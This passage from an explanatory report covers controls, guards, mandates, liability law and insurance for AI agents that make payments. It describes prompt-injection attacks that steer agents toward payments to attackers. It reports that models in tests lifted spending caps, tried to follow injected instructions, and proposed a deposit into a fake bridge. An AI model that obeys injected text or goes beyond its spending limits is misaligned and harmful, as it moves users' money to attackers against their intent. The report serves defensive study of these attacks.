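| Narrow credentials | Reduces what an attacker can read | Prevents payment if the credential can't pay | Helps if the key opens only the models the application needs |
| Short-lived credentials | Shortens the use of stolen tokens | Shortens the use of stolen tokens | Shortens the use of stolen keys |
| Restricted outbound channels | Reduces or stops the leak | Little effect unless the restriction covers payees | Limits distribution by the application, but not copying by its user |
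| Generation quota | Little effect | No effect | Caps the output |
| Spending quota | No effect on most leaks | Caps the loss | Caps output only if it covers model use |

### Comparing payment controls

Payment controls work best when the agent can't change them. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) covers a November report by Cornell Tech and Yale researchers that nine of ten models lifted a spending cap in tests. Only an account that the agent can't use should therefore be able to change a cap.

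| Control | What it stops | What can still get through | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on each payment and on the daily total | Large losses | Payments that stay below both caps | Large legitimate payments have to wait |
| List of approved payees | Payments to strangers | Overpayment, or an order from an approved shop that sells gift cards | Someone has to approve each new payee |
| Check by the receiving service | Orders that conflict with that service's records | Orders that look normal to it | Some legitimate orders fail, and not every service checks |
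| Confirmation on a separate device | Payments the user recognises as wrong | Payments the user approves without reading | An interruption for every payment it covers |

The receiving service, such as a bank, payment processor or shop, has information that the agent can't change, such as the name on a bank account or the record of whether a customer returned goods. But it usually doesn't know what the user asked the agent to do. For example, a shop that receives a valid order for a £40 shirt can't tell that the customer only wanted to compare prices.

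Confirmation can catch that mistake because the user knows what they asked for. The payment service should send the confirmation request straight to a device that the agent can neither read nor operate. Confirmation works best when it is reserved for unusual payments, because someone who sees thirty requests a day may not read them.

An approved-payee list is the strongest single control for an agent that pays the same people repeatedly. For a travel assistant that books a different hotel every week, a low payment cap with confirmation for larger amounts makes more sense.

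### Proof-gated signing

A cryptocurrency payment needs more checking because one transaction can do several things at once. Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, puts a guard between the agent and the private key that signs transactions. The agent can propose a transaction but can't sign one. Before signing, the guard does the following:

1. It runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records what would change, including balances, ownership and other programs' permission to spend the wallet's tokens.
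2. It refuses the transaction if money would go to an ordinary account that isn't on the payee list, or if an approved payee would receive more than their cap. It also refuses if an untrusted program would keep permission to spend, or if the wallet would lose ownership of something it controls.
3. It compares what leaves the wallet with what comes back. In Ghosh's tests, the unexplained loss could be no more than 3% of the outgoing value plus $25, and no more than $5,000 in total per session. A program called a solver checks that this holds for every price within 0.5% of the current one.
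4. It attaches minimum results to the signed transaction, such as the amount that a payee must receive. The wallet cancels the whole transaction if the real result falls short.

The last step matters because the blockchain can change after the check. In one of Ghosh's scenarios, the attacker controls a token that charges a fee on every transfer. The attacker sets the fee to zero during the check, then raises it to as much as 90%. The wallet sends the intended amount, but the payee receives only part of it. Requiring that the payee receive a minimum amount catches this.

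Ghosh compared the guard with a fixed list of approved programs, recipients and actions in 260 scripted scenarios (140 attacks and 120 legitimate transactions). The guard prevented 94% of the attacks and allowed 97.5% of the legitimate transactions, compared with 71% and 83% for the list. Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so these rates don't predict how well the guard would do against real attackers.

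All nine attacks that got past the guard drained money slowly. The attacker's exchange took about 1.8% of each trade, which was within the limit, over 20 to 30 trades. The session budget limited the attacker's gain to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 with no defence. Each new session has a new budget, so an attacker who could do this in ten sessions might take more than $45,000. The budget also doesn't cover payments to approved payees, which the guard treats as explained. Only the payee's own cap, which was $20,000 for one payee in the tests, limits an overpayment.

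Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model operate the wallet, with each model attempting the same ten tasks once. Six of the tasks contained an indirect injection. Both models ignored a forged invoice and a fake exchange. Haiku's output indicated that it had tried to follow two other injections, but a safety filter in the agent software blocked the calls before they reached the guard.

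Both models did propose a deposit into a fake bridge. A bridge is a service that moves cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another, and this one appeared in documentation that the agents read. The deposit looked like a normal step in the task, but the money would have gone to the attacker. The guard blocked the deposit because value would leave the wallet and nothing would come back, and the fixed list blocked it too. In a separate scripted test of the same attack, a Claude model acting as reviewer approved every deposit.

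The guard refused the deposit because it brought no immediate return, not because it recognised that the bridge was fake. A genuine bridge takes deposits in the same way, so the guard would refuse that too unless the owner had approved the bridge. Safety then depends on the quality of the owner's approved list. Each model attempted each task only once, and the agents knew they were on a test network, so the episodes show that capable models can miss a fake service but provide little evidence of how often they do.

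### Mandates and what a signature proves

When Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025, it defined three kinds of signed mandate. An intent mandate records the limits on a purchase that the agent may complete while the user is away. A cart mandate records the exact items and price that the user approved. A payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. The details may change between versions, so a developer should check which version the payment provider supports.

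These records address a weakness of ordinary access tokens. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), by Aashis Luitel, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent may still hold a token that the user approved weeks earlier, and the shop, which never sees the instruction not to buy, will accept it. Luitel proposes a signed record that links the account, the agent and the task, with limits that other companies can check before each action.

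A valid signature proves that someone with the right key signed a record and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the signer was the user, since a thief may have the key. It also doesn't prove that the screen showed the whole purchase, which is how the gift card in Unit 42's scenario got through, or that the software correctly turned the user's request into limits. Luitel's proposal addresses this last problem by having the user approve the structured limits before the agent starts.

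A purchase can also comply with a correct mandate and still benefit an attacker. If the user signs a mandate for running shoes costing up to £100, a poisoned web page could direct the agent to a worthless £95 pair from the attacker's shop. Every signature would be valid and the price within the limit. A mandate that named approved shops would prevent this, but the agent could miss a better offer elsewhere. Whether a signed mandate makes the user liable for such a purchase is a separate legal question.

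### Paying an invoice

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices from a mailbox and pays suppliers from an account that holds £60,000. A real supplier is due £1,200. The bank enforces four controls:

- a cap of £5,000 per payment and £10,000 per day
- a list of suppliers' account numbers, which only the finance manager can edit, from a device the agent can't use
- a check that the payee's name matches the name on the account
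- confirmation on the manager's phone for payments above £1,000

The table shows how each control would work on its own against four attacks.

| Attack | Caps | Supplier list | Name check | Phone confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forged copy of the £1,200 invoice with the attacker's account number | Allow it | Stops it | Stops it if the agent enters the supplier's name | Stops it if the manager notices the new account |
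| An injected instruction to send £50,000 to the attacker | Stop it | Stops it | Allows it if the attacker supplies a matching name | Stops it if the manager reads the request |
| A stolen payment key, used for 11 payments of £900 to the attacker | Allow all £9,900 | Stops it | Allows it if the names match | Allows it |
| 20 false invoices of £45 from a dishonest supplier on the list | Allow all £900 | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |

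The small invoices pass all four controls. Repeated over 20 working days, they would cost the company £18,000. A monthly limit for each supplier would cap the loss. If this supplier normally bills £250 a month, the limit could be £300. The company could also require every invoice to match an order that an employee placed. This would stop false invoices altogether but wouldn't work for bills without an order, such as electricity.

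A CaMeL-style rule against payments with untrusted details would be too strict here, because the £1,200 amount appears only in the supplier's email. The company could let the agent take the amount from the invoice but require the account number to come from the supplier list. At worst, a forged invoice would then cause an unnecessary payment to the real supplier, which the company could probably recover. The dishonest supplier's invoices would still pass this check.

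How much these limits reduce the application's usefulness depends on the company's normal payments. Assume it pays 200 invoices a month. Ten come from new suppliers or have changed bank details, and the manager spends ten minutes checking each. Another 15 are above £1,000, and confirming each takes two minutes. Two of those 15 are above the £5,000 cap, so the manager has to pay them by hand, which takes an extra five minutes each.

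That comes to 140 minutes a month, and the agent still pays 175 of the 200 invoices without help. If the manager confirmed all 200 by phone, confirmation alone would take 400 minutes. The manager could then spot the £45 invoices, but someone approving 200 payments a month may well stop looking closely at the small ones.

If a bank doesn't offer all these controls for payments made by software, the company can give the payment key to a small separate program that enforces the limits, much as Ghosh's guard does. The agent sends payment requests to that program and never holds the key. An attacker who takes over the agent can still submit requests, but those requests have to pass the same checks. The program has to run under a different login from the agent, or the attacker could change its limits.

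## Deciding whether a payment was authorised and who bears the loss

When an agent sends money that it shouldn't have, the loss may fall on the user, the bank, the shop or the company that supplied the agent. This usually depends on whether the payment was authorised, and people use that word for four different things:

- Technical permission: the payment system accepted the credentials. A thief with a copied token has this.
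- General delegation: the user has told the agent that it may make payments of some kind, such as paying household bills.
- Consent to a particular payment: the user has agreed to this payee and this amount.
- Consent obtained by deception: the user agreed, but only because someone misled them about the payee or the purpose.

Grok's wallet had technical permission to send its tokens, but nobody at xAI had agreed to the transfer. Lobstar Wilde's owner had let it trade but hadn't agreed that it could give away everything it held. Valid credentials therefore don't show that either transfer was authorised, and even a signed mandate doesn't rule out deception.

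### US bank accounts and debit cards

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, limit what consumers can lose from their bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and the consumer receives no benefit from it. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes the definition with its three exceptions. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if:

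1. the consumer furnished the access device to the person who initiated it, and hasn't told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised
2. the consumer, or someone working with the consumer, initiated it with fraudulent intent
3. the bank or its employee initiated it

An access device is a card, code or other means of access that the consumer can use to initiate transfers. Consumers who are tricked into sending money themselves generally have no claim under these rules, because they initiated the transfer.

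If a transfer is unauthorised, the consumer's share of the loss depends on how quickly they report it, under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*:

| When the consumer tells the bank | Most the consumer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the access device was lost or stolen | $50 |
| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | No fixed limit on transfers made after the 60 days that an earlier report would have prevented |

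The two days don't include the day the consumer learns of the loss. The amount the consumer owes can also depend on when the thief took the money. In an official example from the CFPB (the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau), a consumer learns of a theft on Monday and reports it on Friday. If the thief took $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the consumer owes $500. If the thief took $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, the consumer owes only $150, because at most $50 of the first two days' losses counts.

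The Electronic Fund Transfer Act puts the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised on the bank. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, which implements the act, a bank can't use a consumer's negligence to raise the limits on the consumer's liability.

### Whether an agent is a person furnished with access

The first exception could decide most disputes about hijacked agents. If it applies, the user bears the whole loss, and the $50 and $500 limits don't apply.

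The banks' argument starts with the official commentary on consumers who give a card to a relative or colleague. If that person spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* applies the same reasoning to software. It says a user who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, whether the recipient is a human or an AI, and calls the question "largely settled". The fact that software isn't a human being doesn't help the user much, because a "person" in CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* can be an organisation. The user may therefore have furnished access to the company that runs the agent.

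The consumer's best reply is that the attacker initiated the transfer, since the consumer gave access to the agent's company, not to the attacker. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised when the person who made it got the access device from the consumer through fraud or robbery. But an attacker who injects text never obtains the device and instead influences whoever holds it. A court might compare this with a con artist persuading the consumer's cousin, who is holding the consumer's debit card, to send money, and that comparison probably favours the bank.

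A consumer could also argue that an agent running on their own computer isn't a person. This might backfire, because if the agent is only the consumer's tool, the bank can say that the consumer initiated the transfer. The form of access may matter more. A token with a $100 limit that a bank issues to an application is a less obvious case of furnishing an access device than a shared password, because the consumer can't use the token themselves and the bank knew its limits.

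The banks' argument looks strong when an agent holding the user's password misreads a request, but weaker when an outsider hijacks the agent, so "largely settled" seems too confident for the second situation. Regulators have indicated that the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect lawsuits. In November, a Treasury nominee declined to take a position when a senator asked who should be responsible for a rogue agent's transfer, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

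Banks have tried to settle the matter by contract. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo's terms treat every transaction that a customer's agent initiates as authorised by the customer. Under JPMorgan Chase's agreement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything it does. Citibank's updated agreement makes customers responsible for what their agents do, and TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that this includes losses after someone hacks the agent.

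Such terms may have less effect than they appear to. The act doesn't let consumers waive its protections by agreement, and Regulation E honours an agreement on liability when it is more generous to the consumer. If a transfer is unauthorised under the federal definition, calling it authorised in a contract shouldn't change that. But if the exception for furnished access applies, the bank can rely on that exception without the contract.

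A user who stops trusting an agent should disconnect it and also tell the bank. The exception ends when the bank receives notice, and changing a setting in the agent's app doesn't notify the bank. The user should name the agent and its supplier, and record when they gave notice.

### US credit cards, business accounts and wires

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to believe that the person could act for the cardholder. According to Mondaq, apparent authority arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

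Credit cards still give a user a better chance of recovering the money, because a cardholder can dispute a charge for goods that they didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed. According to Mondaq, the shop will probably bear that loss.

Regulation E protects only consumers. For the company whose agent pays invoices, bank transfers mostly come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. If the company and its bank agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally bound by a payment order even if it never authorised it. The company should therefore negotiate a procedure that accounts for agents. If the procedure accepts a single key, the company largely bears the loss when that key is stolen. Also requiring a manager's confirmation gives the company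 a second chance to stop the payment.

Consumer wire transfers have traditionally come under the same state law, but that may be changing. *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* (Dryhurst and Mezzino, 2026) describes a Bank of America customer who lost $106,000 after a caller posing as bank staff took control of his phone. He reported the fraud within minutes, but the bank treated the transfers as wires outside the federal limits.

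### The European Union

Under Article 64 of the second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with the payment provider. A payment without that consent is unauthorised, and the directive has no general exception for payments made by people to whom the payer gave access.

The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after learning of it, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the payer and reports those grounds to the national authority. The payer must notify the bank without undue delay, and no later than 13 months after the payment. Records showing that someone used the right credentials aren't necessarily enough to prove consent.

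The payer may have to bear up to €50 when someone misuses a lost or stolen payment instrument, but nothing if the payer couldn't have detected the loss or theft before the payment. Payers bear all the losses if they acted fraudulently, or if they intentionally or through gross negligence broke their duty to protect their credentials. The directive's recitals describe gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN next to the card where anyone can read it.

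A dispute about a hijacked agent would therefore depend partly on whether the customer was grossly negligent in giving it a bank password. The bank could point out that its terms forbid sharing passwords and that it has warned customers about agents. The customer could answer that the product was designed to ask for the password and that many careful people use it. National courts would decide this on the facts, and the result could differ between countries.

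The bank and the customer may also dispute whether the customer consented. A customer can consent to a series of payments in advance, so the bank might claim that "pay my bills" covered the forged one. That claim is weak if the customer and the bank never agreed that an agent could give consent in this way.

Licensed services can initiate payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. If an agent's supplier has such a licence, using the agent doesn't breach the customer's duty to protect their credentials. The customer can claim a refund from the bank for an unauthorised payment, and the bank can then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was liable.

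For most online payments, banks must also require strong customer authentication: at least two independent proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint, tied to the exact amount and payee. If a hijacked agent needed this approval, the user would see a stranger's name as the payee. Some small payments and payments to trusted payees are exempt. If the bank didn't require strong authentication, the payer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

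In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive to replace the 2015 rules. The new rules would make providers refund customers deceived by someone impersonating their provider, and make providers liable if they failed to put proper fraud prevention in place. The new regulation applies only after a transition period, so the 2015 rules still govern payments made in 2026.

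The refund for impersonation would not help most users of hijacked agents, because the attacker usually deceives the agent and doesn't pose as the bank. An attack would come much closer to impersonation if it got a bank's own assistant to tell a customer to move money, which Blue41's test suggested was possible at bunq.

### The United Kingdom

British law still has rules on unauthorised payments similar to those in the 2015 directive. In most cases, the bank must refund the payer by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most £35 of the loss unless they were grossly negligent, in which case they can be liable for all of it.

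For deceived customers, the UK goes further. In an authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks a person into sending the money themselves. Since October 2024, rules made by the Payment Systems Regulator have required banks to reimburse victims who paid by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the country's two main systems for bank transfers:

- The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the bank can deduct an excess of up to £100.
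- The victim has 13 months from the last payment to claim, and should normally get the money within five business days. The bank can take up to 35 if it needs more information.
- The sending and receiving banks each pay half.
- The bank can refuse if the victim was grossly negligent, unless the victim was vulnerable in a way that affected their ability to protect themselves.

The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and charities. They exclude card payments, international payments and ordinary disputes with a seller.

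The rules for payments that a consumer was tricked into authorising were written for a criminal who deceives the consumer, whereas a prompt injection deceives the consumer's agent. The consumer could argue that they were tricked through their agent. The bank could answer that the consumer believed nothing false and made no decision. If the consumer never consented to the payment, they can instead claim under the rules for unauthorised payments. But they could lose both claims if the bank treats the payment as authorised because they appointed the agent, and then denies that anyone deceived them.

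English case law on human agents may also bear on this. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the Supreme Court said that a bank must make enquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's agent is giving payment instructions in order to defraud the customer. It is an open question whether a hijacked AI agent could trigger the same duty. A bank that can't tell the agent from the customer would have little reason to be suspicious.

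### Crypto transfers

If a user holds the key to their own cryptocurrency wallet, no institution holds the account, so none of these rules require anyone to refund the payment. The position is more complicated when an exchange holds the wallet.

A US federal court in New York accepted in *Rider v. Uphold* (2023) that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act could cover cryptocurrency. The CFPB proposed in January 2025 to interpret the act as covering some crypto wallets, then withdrew the proposal in May. A consumer can still sue, but can't rely on the act's $50 limit on liability.

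EU payment law applies to cash, money in bank accounts and electronic money, so it doesn't cover bitcoin or ether. Stablecoins tied to a single official currency count as electronic money, so some transfers of them through a licensed provider may be covered. EU crypto law makes a custodian liable, up to market value, for assets lost through an incident attributable to it. That could help after someone steals keys from an exchange, but it wouldn't help a user whose own agent ordered the transfer.

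In Britain, victims often send pounds to their own account at an exchange and then send cryptocurrency to the criminal. The APP rules don't cover the first payment, which goes to an account the victim controls, or the second, which doesn't use Faster Payments or CHAPS.

### Four cases

These invented cases differ in who chose the payment and what the user knew:

1. Anna gives an agent her bank login so that it can pay bills. A hidden instruction in an email makes it send 1,800 to a stranger.
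2. Ben asks an agent to buy four chairs at 60 each. It misreads the request and orders forty, which costs 2,400 instead of 240. There is no attacker.
3. Carla's agent is working normally, but a thief copies her payment token from the supplier's server and takes 900 directly.
4. Dana approves a cart costing 260 on a screen that shows only the total. It includes a 100 gift card that an attacker's text added, and the shop emails the card to the attacker.

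The table assumes that the amounts are in local currency and that each user reports the problem as soon as they learn of it.

| Case | US bank account or debit card | US credit card | EU bank account | UK bank account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, 1,800 to a stranger | Unsettled: all of it if she furnished access, otherwise at most $50 | Unsettled: all of it if the agent had apparent authority, otherwise at most $50 | Bank refunds her, unless the agent's payment counts as consent or she was grossly negligent | The same, with a possible APP claim if the payment counts as authorised |
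| Ben, 2,160 too much | Ben, as against the bank | Ben, unless he can dispute goods he refuses to accept | Probably Ben, but he can usually return the chairs | Probably Ben, but he can usually return the chairs |
| Carla, 900 to a thief | Bank, except for at most $50 | Card issuer, except for at most $50 | Bank, except for at most €50, and often all of it | Bank, except for at most £35, and often all of it |
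| Dana, 100 gift card | Dana, as against the bank | Dana can dispute the gift card, and the shop may bear the loss | Dana, as against the bank | Dana, as against the bank |

Anna's result is the least certain because it depends on questions that no court has clearly answered. It would also change if she had used a narrower form of access, such as one where the bank required her to confirm each new payee on her phone. She could then have seen the stranger's name, and if she had approved it without reading, her case would look more like Dana's.

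Ben asked the agent to buy chairs and it did, so he will find it hard to argue that it had no authority. He also receives the chairs he paid for. In the EU and the UK, consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, so he may lose only the cost of sending back thirty-six chairs. He wouldn't have that right if the agent had booked forty concert tickets for a fixed date.

Carla has the strongest claim because she gave access to the supplier, and the thief stole it without her involvement. The theft is difficult to prove, since the bank may see the same token it has accepted for months. She should ask the supplier to confirm the theft in writing and to provide logs showing that her agent did not make the payment.

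Dana agreed to the amount and the shop, which is what banks usually check, so she has a better claim against whoever hid the item than against her bank. If the shop's own checkout left it off the screen, she can complain to the shop. If the agent's supplier built the summary, it makes more sense to complain to the supplier.

### Claims against the agent's supplier

Rules about banks and customers don't settle whether a user can recover losses from the company that supplied the agent. A Mondaq article describes this as the real risk, because existing law doesn't say what happens when an agent exceeds its authority. The supplier's contract may also severely limit the claim. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions. Under such a cap, a company that pays $200 a month could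 recover at most $2,400, however much money the agent had sent.

Card networks have begun to set conditions for suppliers. Mondaq reports that Visa requires suppliers to register, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match that instruction and keep records. A supplier that follows these rules may avoid network penalties, but its customers can still sue it.

Kiplinger describes American Express as the only credit card provider that protects users against incorrect purchases by AI, but doesn't give the terms. Ben's forty chairs are the sort of mistake that "incorrect" suggests, while Anna's hijacked payment might count as fraud and Dana's gift card might count as a purchase she approved. Before relying on the cover, a cardholder would need to know which agents qualify, whether manipulation by an outsider counts as an error, how much the company will pay and whether the buyer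 has to return the goods.

In a joint paper issued on 22 September 2026, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, six banks, including NatWest, ING and Bank of America, warned of more fraud, scams and disputes. They complained of "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026), and said that dispute procedures leave out some of the companies involved.

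Six banks proposed that liability should reflect where risks and errors enter a transaction, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026). This works well for Carla, whose token leaked from one supplier, but it gives no clear answer for Anna, because the error might have entered with the mail service that delivered the attacker's text, the developer that connected the mailbox to her bank, the maker of the model that followed the instruction, or Anna herself. The principles are voluntary and have no timetable, and banks have an interest in moving losses towards technology companies. The proposal may still be right, since the supplier is often the only party that could have prevented the payment.

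The banks also want auditable records of the customer's instructions, identity and intent. At present, a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). A US Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. Luitel points out in Fortune that the bill would not expressly require anyone to link those records to the shop's and the payment service's. In the meantime, ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises users to keep their own copies of the instructions, spending limits and approvals they gave.

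### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues proposed a way to compensate users without a long argument over such records. In verifiable agent insurance, published in October 2026, the supplier promises that its agent will follow specific rules and deposits money to back the promise. It works like this:

1. The supplier writes a rule that software can check, such as "no payment above $200 and none to a merchant outside this list". It fixes a payout and puts a reserve into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out money under set conditions.
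2. While the agent works, recording software logs each tool call, its details and its reported result, along with any approval the user gave.
3. After each record, the software sends the user a signed hash, a short code calculated from the log so far. Any later change to those records would produce a different hash. The software also stores hashes on the blockchain at intervals.
4. A user who thinks the agent broke the rule files a claim and posts a bond, which discourages baseless claims.
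5. The supplier has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which checks it against the hashes and then against the rule.
6. If the agent broke the rule, or the supplier can't produce a matching log, the contract pays the user and returns the bond.

The payout is fixed in advance, so it may be much smaller than the loss. The reserve can also run out. In Hua and colleagues' example, a reserve of 1 ETH covers ten payouts of 0.1 ETH. If a poisoned web page hijacked the agents of a hundred users, ninety would have to wait for the supplier to add money. A dishonest supplier could also trigger violations in its own sessions and collect the reserve before its customers did.

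In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one (63.6%). The detection rate rose to 79.8% when the researchers changed two of the benchmarks to log more information, such as explicit records of the user's permission. The system also flagged about 7% of the runs that contained no violation.

These averages depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied 427 of the 709 violations and had a detection rate of 93%. The researchers knew the aims of the AgentDojo attacks and wrote rules to match. One rule forbade messages containing the exact phishing link used in an attack, but a supplier could not know that link beforehand. On the other two benchmarks together, the system detected 18% of violations with the original logs and 59% with the improved ones. These lower figures are probably a better guide to how the system would perform with ordinary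 company policies.

A log can show which payee and amount the agent gave the payment tool and whether the user had approved that exact call beforehand, but not what the user understood. If Dana approved the cart, the log contains a valid approval for the right amount, and the rule was kept. Anna could claim if the stranger was not on the approved list. Ben could claim only if 2,400 was over the agreed limit, because no simple rule captures what he meant by four chairs. Carla could not claim, because the thief never used her agent and the log contains no payment.

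A system can also fail to recognise permission given in ordinary language. In one false alarm, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and typed her address into the request. The system flagged the email because her address wasn't on its formal list of recipients. A payment could be wrongly flagged in the same way when a user names a new payee in a chat.

The log is reliable only if the supplier installed the recording software correctly and the agent can't alter that software. The log contains only the result that the tool reported, which doesn't prove that the money moved. When the agent runs a command on a computer, the log shows the command and whether the user approved it, but the system can't check what the command did.
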